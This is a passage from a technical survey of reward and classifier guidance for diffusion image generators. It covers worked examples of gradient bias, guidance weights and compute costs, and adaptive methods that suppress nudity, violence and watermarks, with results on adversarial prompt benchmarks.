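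By Bayes' rule, the odds that x_t came from +1 are 9 · e^(2.83 · x_t). These odds determine the probability that the finished value is acceptable. They also determine the clean estimate, because the finished value can only be +1 or −1. The table gives the results for two noisy values.

| Quantity | x_t = −0.5 | x_t = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of an acceptable result | 68.6% | 11.5% |
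| Clean estimate | 0.37 | −0.77 |
| Classifier's score for the clean estimate | 97.6% | 0.04% |
| Exact gradient | 0.89 | 2.50 |
| Gradient from the clean estimate | 0.29 | 5.73 |
| New clean estimate with the exact gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New clean estimate with the approximate gradient | 0.58 | 3.28 |

At x_t = −0.5, the finished sample has almost a one-in-three chance of being unwanted. The clean estimate is 0.37, a weighted average of the two possible outcomes that no finished sample can equal. This estimate lies on the acceptable side of the classifier's boundary, and the classifier gives it a 97.6% probability of being acceptable. The gradient is therefore about a third of what it should be.

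At x_t = −1.5 the error is in the other direction, and the approximate gradient is more than twice the exact one. An acceptable result has a probability of 11.5%, but the classifier gives the clean estimate only 0.04%.

The last two rows show how these errors affect the image. With the exact gradient and ω = 1, the new clean estimate is +1 in both cases, which is the only acceptable value. With the approximate gradient, it reaches only 0.58 in one case and overshoots to 3.28 in the other, far outside the data. A comparable error in a real image could leave an unwanted feature in place or produce colours and textures that the generator would never make by itself.

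Adjusting the guidance weight cannot correct both errors. An ω of about 3 would bring the weak gradient up to the right size, but it would also raise the other gradient to about 18, seven times too large. Jeon and Kim mention LGD, a method that reduces the bias by scoring several random samples around the clean estimate instead of the estimate alone. This brings the calculation closer to an average of rewards.

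### The guidance weight

In their first experiments, Dhariwal and Nichol found that ω = 1 was too weak. They used a generator that did not take the class as an input. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but people would not have recognized them as that class. Increasing the weight raised the probabilities to nearly 100% and made the images recognizable to people. FID was 12.0 at a weight of 10, compared with 33.0 at a weight of 1 and 26.2 without guidance.

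A high guidance weight reduced variety. Recall, which measures variety as the share of real images that fall within the range covered by the generated ones, was 0.63 without guidance, 0.65 at a weight of 1 and 0.44 at a weight of 10. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also warns that classifier guidance noticeably reduces variety, and gives weights above 1 as typical.

These results do not mean that suppression needs a weight of 10. Choosing one class out of 1,000 requires a large change to the generator's output, whereas removing a watermark from 11.4% of church images leaves most of the output unchanged.

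To justify larger weights, Dhariwal and Nichol point out that ω · ∇ log r is the gradient of log r^ω. It seems to follow that guidance with weight ω samples from p(x) · r(x)^ω, and Yoon and colleagues offer this as one reading of their own method, while also calling weights above 1 a heuristic. The identity is correct at any single noise level, but the noise levels do not fit together. Sampling from p · r^ω requires the gradient of

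log E[r(x_0)^ω | x_t]

and guidance with weight ω uses the gradient of

ω · log E[r(x_0) | x_t]

These differ because the result depends on whether the averaging or the raising to a power comes first. Suppose half of the possible finished images have r = 0.9 and half have r = 0.1. The average of r² is 0.41, but the square of the average is 0.25. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "soft value function" for the function that exact sampling needs, which scores a noisy image by the reward at the end of sampling. The paper treats the various guidance methods as different ways of approximating this function.

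The one-number example shows how large the difference can be. The classifier's scores are practically 0 and 1, so p · r⁵ is almost the same target as p · r. But at x_t = −0.5, guidance with ω = 5 and the exact gradient moves the clean estimate to 3.5 instead of 1. Later steps could pull the value back to +1, because that is the only acceptable value. A real generator has many acceptable images, and a strong push tends to favour those least like the unwanted ones.

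Yoon and colleagues used guidance weights from 1 to 5 in their main experiments. An ensemble adds up the gradients of all its networks, so the weights are easier to compare after multiplying each one by the number of networks.

| Unwanted feature | Networks | ω | ω × networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke through a seven | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Face with a tench | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Watermark on a church | 5 | 2 | 10 |
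| Broken bedroom | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Embedded text (Stable Diffusion) | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The tench has the highest ω but one of the lowest totals. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the weight needs to roughly double for much larger images, and again when the generator takes text as input. The totals fit this pattern, but five tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks differ in difficulty and in the type of reward model. An operator still has to find the weight for each generator by trial and error.

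### Latent and flow-matching models

In a latent diffusion model, the sampler can decode its estimate of the clean latent and score the image with an ordinary classifier. It then backpropagates through the classifier, decoder and denoiser to get the gradient. Yoon and colleagues chose this method for the church generator because training a reward model on noisy latents would have added complications.

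Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, require different formulas but the same idea. In these models t runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise, and the mixture is x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0, so the clean estimate is x_t − t · v. Converting the changed noise prediction into a velocity gives

v̂ = v − ω · t/(1 − t) · ∇ log r_t(x_t)

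The factor t/(1 − t) becomes extremely large near pure noise, so it amplifies any error in the gradient there. Practical methods therefore usually set their own schedule for the strength of the correction.

### Why the gradient is expensive

Without guidance, each sampling step only runs the denoiser forward. Guidance through the clean estimate also requires a backward pass through every layer of the denoiser to compute how a change in x_t would affect the score. This pass uses the intermediate results of every layer, so the sampler must either store them or recompute them.

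Jeon and Kim timed this on two versions of FLUX.2-klein, a flow-matching generator that makes an image in four steps. The 4-billion-parameter version took 0.61 seconds per image without guidance and 2.75 seconds with DPS. The backward pass through the denoiser took 41% of the guided time on that version and 51% on the 9-billion-parameter version. Their method, RadAG, shortens the backward pass. The table gives seconds per image.

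| Stage | DPS, 4B | RadAG, 4B | DPS, 9B | RadAG, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, forward | 0.52 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| Decoder and reward model, both directions | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Denoiser, backward | 1.13 | 0.19 | 2.36 | 0.37 |
| Other | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Total | 2.75 | 1.91 | 4.66 | 2.80 |

Attention logits in the denoiser determine how much each part of the image draws on information from each of the others. RadAG calculates the gradient of the reward with respect to these logits in one late block and stops the backward pass there. On the smaller model, the pass covers only the last 4 of 25 blocks.

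The method then changes those logits in the direction that lowers the reward, and reruns the last few blocks to get a deliberately worse prediction, v_adv. The final prediction moves away from it:

v̂ = v + w · (v − v_adv)

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, except that the worse prediction replaces the one made without a prompt. Jeon and Kim prove that the step raises the reward of the clean estimate if the change to the logits is small enough. The changes they use in practice are not small, so the evidence that the method works comes from their experiments.

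The reward was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. On the smaller FLUX model, the average score was 22.89 without guidance, 23.03 with DPS and 25.29 with RadAG. Using a late block was faster and more effective than using an early one. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, RadAG again scored higher than DPS and took 7.5 seconds per image, compared with 10.3 for DPS. FreeDoM scored slightly higher than RadAG but took 17.1 seconds.

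RadAG's advantage over DPS depends on the denoiser's architecture. SDXL, an older generator, uses a U-shaped network, and stopping the backward pass in the middle worked best. The pass still had to go through the whole second half of the network, so RadAG took 39.4 seconds, barely less than DPS at 40.0, and DPS scored higher. RadAG also saved no memory on the FLUX models. Generating four images at a time on the smaller FLUX model took 35.8 GiB with RadAG, 35.1 GiB with DPS, and 13.2 GiB with a search method that uses no gradients.

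None of these tests involved unwanted content. Jeon and Kim found that PickScore depends mainly on attention to the objects in an image, which gives some hope that the method can remove a visible object. It has not been tested on removing faint watermarks or resisting adversarial prompts.

### Leaving out the denoiser's backward pass

Other methods replace the backward pass with an estimate. What they have to estimate is how the clean estimate changes when x_t changes:

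∂x̂_0/∂x_t = (I + (1 − α_t) · ∇² log p_t(x_t)) / √α_t

Here I is the identity matrix and ∇² log p_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density. LAGS, a 2026 method that Jeon and Kim describe, uses finite differences to get the effect of the second-derivative term. It runs the denoiser at x_t and at a point slightly further along the classifier's gradient, then takes the difference between the two predictions. This takes one extra forward pass per step. Going by Jeon and Kim's timings for DPS, replacing the backward pass with another forward pass would save about 0.6 of the 2.75 seconds on the smaller FLUX model.

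The gradient can be approximated with less compute by ignoring how the predicted noise depends on x_t, as Tan and colleagues do. Their algorithm predicts the noise, moves the latent to the next step, and then differentiates the classifier's score with respect to the new latent while keeping the earlier prediction fixed. The gradient therefore goes through the classifier and the decoder but not the denoiser.

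Ignoring the denoiser's derivative makes the gradient less accurate. In the one-number example, the clean estimate at x_t = −1.5 changes by only 0.57 per unit change in x_t, because the outcome is already fairly certain. Keeping the predicted noise fixed raises this rate to 1.41, which raises the gradient from 5.73 to 14.1, even further from the exact value of 2.50. In a real image, the derivative also weakens changes in directions where plausible images do not vary. Omitting it may contribute to the artificial texture that Tan and colleagues noticed in some steered images, although they did not test this.

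Reward models for noisy images avoid the problem because they score x_t directly, so the gradient never passes through the denoiser, but they need additional training. StitchVM, another 2026 method that Jeon and Kim mention, reduces this training by joining the early blocks of a frozen diffusion model, which can already process noisy images, to the later part of an existing reward model.

### Steering the text embedding

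*Safe Text embedding Guidance*, the method of Na and colleagues, leaves the noisy image alone and changes the encoded prompt c. At a guided step, it scores the clean estimate, calculates the gradient of the score with respect to c, and updates the prompt:

c ← c + ρ · ∇_c r(x̂_0(x_t, c))

The number ρ sets the strength. The denoiser then runs again with the new prompt, and the sampler uses that prediction.

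The advantage is that the generator still makes every prediction from some prompt, even if no actual words correspond to that prompt. Na and colleagues show that, for small ρ, the update adds a term to the score that combines the gradients, with respect to c, of the reward and of the log-probability of the current noisy image. The method therefore favours changes that make the image safer and are also likely under the generator. In their test with points in a plane, a badly scaled reward affected the method much less than it affected guidance applied to the noisy image.

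Everyday images showed a similar difference. On COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 23.22 without guidance, 26.90 with guidance applied to the noisy image and 22.00 with guidance applied to the prompt. The CLIP score fell from 31.96 to 29.97 with guidance on the noisy image and to 31.14 with guidance on the prompt, so even guiding the prompt made images match their captions slightly less well.

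The method also reduced unsafe images from newer generators. On Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, GPT-4o judged 11% of the images from FLUX safe without guidance and 70% safe with the strongest guidance tested. The share rose from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. FID on everyday captions rose by less than 1.3 points for all three models.

The gradient still has to go back through the denoiser to reach the prompt, so this method does not remove the main computational burden. Na and colleagues reduce it by skipping the update at some steps and using half-precision numbers, which take up half the memory. They measured the time to generate a batch of four images from Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity.

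| Setting | Time, full precision | Time, half precision | Safe images, full / half precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.8 s | not reported | 8% / not reported |
| Fastest guided setting | 23.9 s | 14.0 s | 79% / 79% |
| Intermediate setting | 30.4 s | 20.7 s | 88% / 92% |
| Slowest guided setting | 50.8 s | 35.0 s | 92% / 91% |

In full precision, guidance increased memory use from 8.2 GB to 45.4 GB. Half precision reduced this to 22.8 GB. The fastest guided setting took 14.0 seconds, compared with 15.8 seconds without guidance, but it used half precision, which would presumably speed up the unguided generator too. The full-precision times are a better comparison, with guided generation taking 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as unguided generation.

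Steering the prompt also requires a generator that accepts prompts. The generators Yoon and colleagues used for images of the digit 7, churches and bedrooms have no text input, so guidance can suppress unwanted features only by steering the noisy image.

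## Correction methods used during sampling

Adding a reward gradient at each step usually leaves some unwanted images, and it can alter images that were already acceptable. Backward guidance and recurrence remove more of the unwanted images but need more computation. Other methods try to protect acceptable images by steering only at certain steps, in certain parts of the image or for certain prompts.

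### Backward guidance

Raising the guidance weight strengthens steering, but Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* that a high weight often makes sampling unstable, because the image moves away from the region of plausible images faster than the denoiser can bring it back. Roy and Roy reach a similar conclusion from theory in *When Guidance Breaks*.

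Universal guidance was designed to steer a diffusion model with any existing network, such as an object detector or a face recogniser. It introduced backward guidance and applied recurrence to this kind of steering. Yoon and colleagues adapted both to suppress unwanted outputs.

Backward guidance changes the clean estimate directly. The sampler first calculates the guided noise prediction ε̂ in the usual way and converts it into a guided clean estimate:

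x̂_0^fwd = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

Starting from this estimate, it takes B small steps that raise the reward, each of size λ:

x ← x + λ · ∇ log r(x)

The result is a new clean estimate, x̂_0^bwd. The sampler then works out which noise would have produced the current noisy image from this new estimate:

ε̂^bwd = (x_t − √α_t · x̂_0^bwd) / √(1 − α_t)

The sampler uses ε̂^bwd for its next step. So far, only its division of the noisy image x_t into picture and noise has changed, not x_t itself.

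If the B steps change the clean estimate by Δ, they change the noise prediction by −√(α_t/(1 − α_t)) · Δ. The square root rises from about 0.1 when α_t is 0.01 to about 10 when α_t is 0.99, so the same change to the clean estimate has little effect on the noise prediction early in sampling and much more near the end.

These gradients are taken with respect to the clean estimate, so they pass through the reward model, and in a latent model also through the decoder, but not through the denoiser. They therefore take little compute, and the sampler can compute several per step.

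Bansal and colleagues show the benefit of backward guidance with example images from a generator steered by an object detector. With ordinary guidance, the images were realistic, but objects were of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Adding backward guidance corrected both errors. In their examples with Stable Diffusion, ordinary guidance was enough.

Backward guidance cannot correct the reward model's errors. In the one-number example from the previous section, ordinary guidance at x_t = −0.5 moves the clean estimate from 0.37 to 0.58. The classifier gives 0.58 a score of 99.7%, so its gradient there is only 0.03, and backward guidance would hardly move the estimate closer to +1. At x_t = −1.5, ordinary guidance overshoots to 3.28. The classifier's score there is practically 1, so backward guidance would not correct the overshoot either.

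### Recurrence

Strong guidance also tends to leave visible artefacts. Bansal and colleagues tried lowering the guidance weight, but for complicated guidance networks they could not always find a value that gave both a realistic image and the requested content. They solved this with recurrence, an idea they credit partly to Lugmayr and colleagues (2022), who had used it to fill in missing parts of images.

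The sampler takes a guided step from x_t to x_{t−1} and then adds enough new noise ε′ to return to the previous noise level:

x_t′ = √(α_t/α_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t/α_{t−1}) · ε′

It then repeats the guided step from x_t′. After R passes at the same noise level, it continues with the last x_{t−1}.

Recurrence can repair damage caused by a guidance step. A reward gradient can push pixel values into combinations that never occur in plausible images. Recurrence adds new noise that covers part of this damage, and the denoiser then makes a new prediction based on what plausible images look like. Bansal and colleagues describe recurrence as a way to explore different plausible images at the same noise level until one also satisfies the guidance.

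In the one-number example, suppose the sampler is at x_t = −1.5, a step raises the share of signal variance from 0.5 to 0.55, and the new random noise is zero each time. The table shows the repair over four passes with the approximate gradient.

| Pass | Noisy value | Denoiser's clean estimate | Guided clean estimate | True probability of an acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | −0.77 | 3.28 | 11.5% |
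| 2 | −1.14 | −0.47 | 7.27 | 26.6% |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 66.4% |
| 4 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 72.1% |

The guided estimates of 3.28 and 7.27 are far outside the range of the data. But each step moves only a small part of the way towards the guided estimate, and the denoiser then makes a new estimate between −1 and +1. If the sampler continued after one pass, the chance of an acceptable result would be 15%. After four passes, the chance is 72%, compared with 14% after four passes without guidance.

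Much of this gain comes from applying the gradient four times. A single pass with four times the guidance weight would give a similar chance, 75%, but a guided estimate of 15.4. With recurrence, the push also shrinks as it becomes less necessary, and by the fourth pass it moves the estimate by only 0.1.

### Measured gains and their cost

Yoon and colleagues used R = 4 in all five of their tasks. They added recurrence alone for watermarks and embedded text, and both recurrence and backward guidance with B = 5 for the other tasks. The table shows the share of unwanted images and the number of denoiser calls per image.

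| Unwanted feature | Addition | Guidance alone | With addition | Sampler steps | Denoiser calls with R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke through a seven | Both | 0.60% | 0.42% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Watermark on a church | Recurrence | 1.36% | 0.76% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Face with a tench | Both | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Broken bedroom | Both | 4.56% | 1.36% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Embedded text | Recurrence | 3.86% | 1.24% | 50 | 200 |

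The largest improvements were on the two hardest tasks, where the rate of broken bedrooms fell by 70% and that of embedded text by 68%. The improvement on crossed sevens could be due to chance, because the number of unwanted images fell from about 15 to about 10 in 2,500.

Recurrence alone produced large gains on watermarks and embedded text. Yoon and colleagues did not test backward guidance separately on the other three tasks, so its contribution there is unknown. They also did not compare four passes with a single pass at a higher guidance weight.

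The denoiser call counts understate the computation required. Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of calls for Stable Diffusion to 400. For churches, bedrooms and embedded text, sampling also requires backpropagating the reward gradient through the denoiser on every pass. Backward guidance adds no denoiser calls, but each bedroom image requires 100,000 evaluations of a small classifier (1,000 steps × four passes × five gradient steps × five networks).

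Filtering compares well with guidance on the bedroom images. A filter using the average score of the same five networks left 4.16% broken images at a cut-off of 0.5 and 2.30% at 0.8. Guidance alone left 4.56%, and it did better than the filter only with backward guidance and recurrence. The filter kept 55.8% of the images at the stricter cut-off, so the generator had to make about 1.8 images for each one kept. This takes much less computation than making one image with four times the denoiser calls. Filtering compared far less well with guidance on the tench images.

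Both additions also need tuning. Bansal and colleagues used between 2 and 10 passes depending on the guidance network, and advise choosing the settings separately for each network.

### Steering only where a classifier finds nudity

Recurrence multiplies the computation needed for every image, including those that would never have contained anything unwanted. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses adaptive spatial classifier guidance, which steers sampling only when a classifier detects signs of nudity, and mainly in the part of the image where it detects them.

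The classifier works on noisy latents. Kil and colleagues trained it on 6,000 generated images in four equal classes: ordinary objects, clothed people, nude people, and clothed people with colour artefacts. They made the artefacts by adding patches of coloured noise, extreme saturation and neon blotches, which imitate the damage that strong guidance causes.

At each step, the method first uses Grad-CAM, a standard technique for explaining image classifiers, to identify which parts of the latent contribute to the classifier's score for nudity. Grad-CAM weights each of the classifier's internal feature maps by how strongly it affects the score, adds the weighted maps together, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a saliency map s, with one number for each position in the latent.

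The average of this map, s̄, determines whether to steer. The method compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same quantity on the training images:

harm score = Φ((s̄ − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the harm score is 0.1 or less, the sampler takes an ordinary step. An image scores above 0.1 unless its average saliency is at least 1.28 standard deviations below the training mean, so the method probably steers many images that contain no nudity.

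If the harm score exceeds the threshold, the method converts each position of the saliency map to a number between 0 and 1 in the same way. Positions above a second threshold, which falls during sampling, form a mask m. The steering direction combines two gradients:

g = ∇ log p(clothed person | x_t) − λ_rep · ∇ log p(nude person | x_t)

Because the classifier has four classes, the gradient toward a clothed person and the gradient away from nudity point in different directions. Moving away from nudity alone could produce an object or a damaged image, so the first gradient steers the sample toward a clothed person. With only two classes, the gradients would lie along the same line, and adding the second would only change the strength of the correction.

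Finally, the method multiplies g by a large weight inside the mask and a small weight outside it, then changes the noise prediction:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − √(1 − α_t) · [λ_strong · m + λ_weak · (1 − m)] · g

The rest of the image therefore also receives some steering, but less.

Kil and colleagues tested the harm score and the mask separately and together on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, classified each image as safe, partial nudity, full nudity or irrelevant to the prompt. The table shows the share of images classified as safe or partial nudity, which counted as successes.

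| Version | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.6% | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| Steering everywhere at every step | 86.6% | 64.6% | 53.1% |
| Harm score only | 84.5% | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Mask only | 85.2% | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| Harm score and mask | 88.7% | 83.5% | 59.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from classifier guidance itself. Choosing the steps by harm score made almost no difference on its own, which is consistent with the low threshold. The mask helped on two of the three sets, and the combination gave the best result on all three. The gain on Ring-A-Bell is less certain than it looks because the percentages imply a set of 79 prompts, so the mask alone and the combination differ by seven images.

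Skipping steps is unlikely to improve suppression on adversarial prompts, because it only removes steering. Its main benefit should be less damage to harmless images, but the four-way comparison included no harmless prompts.

The success rates also depend heavily on counting partial nudity as a success. On Ring-A-Bell, 39.2% of the images produced with the full method were safe and 44.3% were partially nude. NudeNet flagged 69.6% of the images, slightly more than the 68.4% it flagged without a defence. On UnlearnDiff, the share flagged rose from 64.1% to 69.7%. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet wrongly flags swimwear and sports clothing, and their examples support this. But an operator who does not allow partial nudity would benefit little from this method alone.

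### Using the generator's own predictions

A text-to-image model already contains information about what nudity looks like, so a method can look for unwanted content without a separate classifier. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, compare three noise predictions from the same noisy image: one for the user's prompt, one for a description of the unwanted content, and one for an empty prompt. The evidence at each step is

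e_t = ‖ε_prompt − ε_empty‖² − ‖ε_prompt − ε_unwanted‖²

This value is positive when the noise prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted content than to the prediction for the empty prompt. An adversarial prompt may contain no explicit words, but it still has to lead the denoiser towards a nude image, and this can be detectable in the noise predictions.

The method combines the current evidence with the evidence from earlier steps:

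P = (k/2) · e_t + (1/T) · Σ κ_s · e_s

The sum runs over the earlier steps s, T is the total number of steps, κ_s is a weight that depends on the noise level, and k controls how much the current step counts. The sampler uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt as long as P stays below a threshold τ. If P exceeds it, the method looks for the smallest change in the noise prediction that would bring P back to τ. The answer has a simple formula:

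ε̂ = ε_prompt − ω_t · (ε_unwanted − ε_empty)

ω_t = (P − τ) / (k · ‖ε_unwanted − ε_empty‖²)

Changing the prediction by this amount lowers P by k · ω_t · ‖ε_unwanted − ε_empty‖², which equals the excess P − τ. The direction is the same as in one common form of negative prompting, but ω_t is zero when there is little evidence of unwanted content and grows in proportion to the excess. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply ω_t by a constant greater than 1 because this improves suppression, so the change is no longer the smallest possible.

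On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Removal Guidance reduced the attack success rate on P4D from 85.4% to 2.6%, while a fixed-strength negative prompt reduced it to 33.8%. On MMA-Diffusion, the rate fell from 94.9% to 16.4% with Concept Removal Guidance and to 45.3% with the negative prompt. The method also works for content other than nudity. On three sets of adversarial prompts for violence, success rates were 96% to 99% without a defence, 63% to 76% with a fixed-strength negative prompt and 25% to 30% with Concept Removal Guidance.

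The score measures how closely the image matches a description, so the result depends on the words the operator chooses. Choi and colleagues caution that the score does not measure whether the content is harmful. The method also requires a generator that accepts prompts.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also uses differences between noise predictions, but adds its correction to an existing safeguard. The paper tests this correction with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers away from a text description of unsafe content, and SAFREE, which filters the encoded prompt.

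At each step, the controller evaluates a suppressing correction and a gentler, balanced one. It calculates the cosine of the angle between each correction and the directions between the noise predictions. This gives three main quantities: how well the correction matches the evidence of unsafe content, how well it preserves the prompted content, and how much these two aims conflict. The controller rejects any correction that would preserve too little or cause too much conflict, then chooses the remaining one that best matches the unsafe evidence. If it rejects both, it adds nothing and relies on the existing safeguard.

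The chosen correction ũ_t is then scaled:

u_t = (1 − ρ_t) · a_t · ũ_t

Here a_t sets the strength and ρ_t reduces the correction when the controller should withdraw. (The paper writes a_t as α_t.)

Adding the controller to SAFREE reduced the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1% to 16.7%. The paper then replaced each of the controller's five stages in turn with SAFREE's normal behaviour.

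| Stage replaced | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Collecting evidence from the current step | 39.4% |
| Calculating the quantities for each correction | 41.9% |
| Choosing the correction | 45.2% |
| Constructing the correction | 46.2% |
| Setting its strength and when to withdraw | 49.2% |

Setting the strength and timing mattered most, but the differences between the stages are fairly small. The five losses add up to more than three times the total gain over SAFREE, so the stages depend on one another, and the table does not show how much each contributes alone. This comparison, like the one by Kil and colleagues, used only adversarial prompts.

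The controller adds only 0.158 seconds to the 4.938 seconds that SAFREE needs per image. On harmless images, FID improved from 25.29 to 20.95, but the CLIP score fell from 30.98 to 30.36, so the images matched their captions slightly less well. The same happened with Safe Latent Diffusion, where FID improved from 36.47 to 32.68 and the CLIP score fell from 29.28 to 28.65.

### Learning when to intervene

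A method can train a small network to set the correction strength instead of calculating it from a formula. *SafeGuide*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses a bell-shaped schedule in which the correction grows, peaks and fades. A network sets the timing and strength of the correction based on the meaning of the prompt and the phase of generation. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which favours choices that lead to a higher reward.

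In *Safety-Guided Flow (Sgf)*, Kim et al. (2026) recommend a simpler rule, which applies strong guidance during a critical window early in sampling and none outside it. Decoupled Safety Control, which responds to the current image, suppressed more nudity than this rule when each was added to SAFREE. The attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion was 16.7% with Decoupled Safety Control and 42.3% with the simpler rule.

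*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) uses an approach similar to SafeGuide's, but its network makes repeated decisions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it makes one at every fifth step of 50. Its main inputs are summary statistics of the latent and the noise prediction, and an estimate of how unsafe the image looks. A separate small network computes this estimate from the clean latent, so the decoder and a full classifier don't have to run each time. The decision network also has a memory of earlier steps.

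It outputs a strength a_t between 0 and 1, and the sampler changes the noise prediction accordingly:

ε̃ = ε_base − K · a_t · d_t

K is a constant that limits the correction. The direction d_t comes from two differences, calculated separately for each number in the latent. The first is how much the prediction changes when the prompt replaces an empty prompt, and the second is how much it changes when a description of unsafe content replaces the empty prompt. If the differences have opposite signs, or the unsafe difference is very small, the method doesn't correct that number. If they have the same sign, the correction is based on the smaller of the two. For example, if the prompt difference is 0.3 and the unsafe difference is 0.5, d_t is 0.3. When Han and Lee removed this restriction and used the full unsafe direction, FID rose from 15.76 to 17.84 and suppression became slightly worse.

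Training rewards the network for lowering the unsafe score from one decision to the next and penalises strong corrections. At the end, it also rewards the network for producing an attractive image that fits the prompt. Without the rewards between steps, 31% of the images for ordinary unsafe prompts were inappropriate, compared with 19% for the full method. Without the final reward, 22% were inappropriate and FID rose to 18.43. Removing the memory raised the share of inappropriate images by only three percentage points.

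Han and Lee also tested an attack that switches from a safe prompt to an unsafe one partway through sampling and adds a disturbance to the latent. When the switch came at step 25, 33% of the images were inappropriate with their network, compared with 68% with SAFREE and 72% without a defence. This shows that the network can respond to a late change. It is less convincing as a security test, because an attacker who can change the prompt and the latent during sampling could probably also turn off the safeguard.

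### Is a fixed strength the problem?

The argument for all these methods is that a fixed strength is too high for harmless prompts and too low for harmful ones. *SP-Guard* (2025) had already proposed selective, prompt-adaptive guidance for similar reasons. A fair test has to try several fixed strengths, since a single one might be badly chosen and make the adaptive method look better than it is. The test also has to measure both suppression and the effect on harmless images.

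Safe Latent Diffusion has four standard settings. When Kil and colleagues tested it on adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, 73.0% of images showed full nudity at the weakest setting and 46.1% at the strongest. Over the same range, FID on everyday captions rose from 11.09 to 18.46. The strongest setting was therefore still too weak for the adversarial prompts, even though it changed harmless images considerably.

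Han and Lee compared their learned strength with a fixed strength of 0.5. They measured the highest share of inappropriate images that a user could expect in a batch of 25 prompts. On adversarial prompts, this share was 69% with the learned strength and 77% with the fixed one. FID was 15.76 with the learned strength and 17.21 with the fixed one, compared with 14.43 without a defence. The learned strength was better on both measures, as the argument predicts, but 0.5 was the only fixed value they tried. The difference in suppression was also smaller than the standard deviation of the learned result.

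Choi and colleagues ran the better test. They varied the settings of their own method and of a fixed negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their method had a higher CLIP score at the same attack success rate. They also compared the two on other generators. FID in this table measures the difference from the undefended generator's images, so a lower value means the defence changed harmless images less.

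| Generator | Attack success on P4D, fixed / adaptive | FID, fixed / adaptive | CLIP score, undefended / fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, random sampler | 33.8% / 2.6% | 51.74 / 36.05 | 31.10 / 30.49 / 30.85 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, deterministic sampler | 29.8% / 2.0% | 45.54 / 17.57 | 31.40 / 30.85 / 31.30 |
| SDXL | 20.5% / 6.0% | 44.81 / 44.77 | 32.13 / 31.71 / 32.07 |
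| Stable Diffusion 3 | 13.9% / 6.0% | 35.83 / 35.46 | 31.90 / 31.72 / 31.78 |

The adaptive method suppressed more nudity than a fixed strength in every case. Its advantage on harmless images was large on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but nearly disappeared on Stable Diffusion 3. On SDXL, FID was practically the same for both, although the adaptive method kept more of the CLIP score. The evidence that a fixed strength is too weak for harmful prompts is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it degrades images from harmless prompts.

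A human study by Choi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked 30 participants to identify the artist's style in images from a generator that was supposed to avoid Van Gogh's. Participants recognised Van Gogh in 83.7% of the relevant images without a defence, 37.6% with a fixed negative prompt and 25.9% with the adaptive method. They identified the other artists in 80.3%, 81.6% and 82.0% of cases, respectively, so the fixed negative prompt had no visible effect on how recognisable those styles were.

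Varying the strength also helps only if the signal is good. Dynamic Negative Guidance, a 2025 method by Koulischer and colleagues, estimates the probability p that the unwanted content is present and sets the strength in proportion to p/(1 − p). This ratio is 9 when p is 0.90 and 99 when p is 0.99, so a small error in a high estimate greatly changes the strength. In Choi and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method beat a fixed negative prompt on P4D and MMA-Diffusion. On the three Ring-A-Bell sets it was no better overall, and its FID was worse (55.97 compared with 51.74).

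The argument applies less to reward guidance than to negative prompts, because a classifier gradient already varies with the image. If the classifier calculates r from an internal score z by the usual formula r = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then

∇ log r = (1 − r) · ∇z

With the same guidance weight and the same ∇z, an image with r = 0.05 receives 95 times as much steering as one with r = 0.99. A negative prompt of fixed strength has no such factor that shrinks when the unwanted content is absent. This may be another reason the harm score alone added so little in the tests by Kil and colleagues, which already used a classifier gradient.

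This natural adjustment works only if harmless images score close to 1. The weighted loss that Yoon and colleagues used deliberately lowers the scores, so an image with a 90% chance of being acceptable still receives more than half of the maximum steering. A threshold below which the sampler does not steer could protect such images, but would also let through more of the unwanted images that the reward model scores too highly.

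## Steering without a classifier gradient

Reward guidance needs a differentiable reward model. If only scores are available, as with a commercial moderation service, an operator can still use them to choose among images. An operator can also steer sampling without a trained classifier, using a text description or example images of the content to avoid.

### Choosing among finished images

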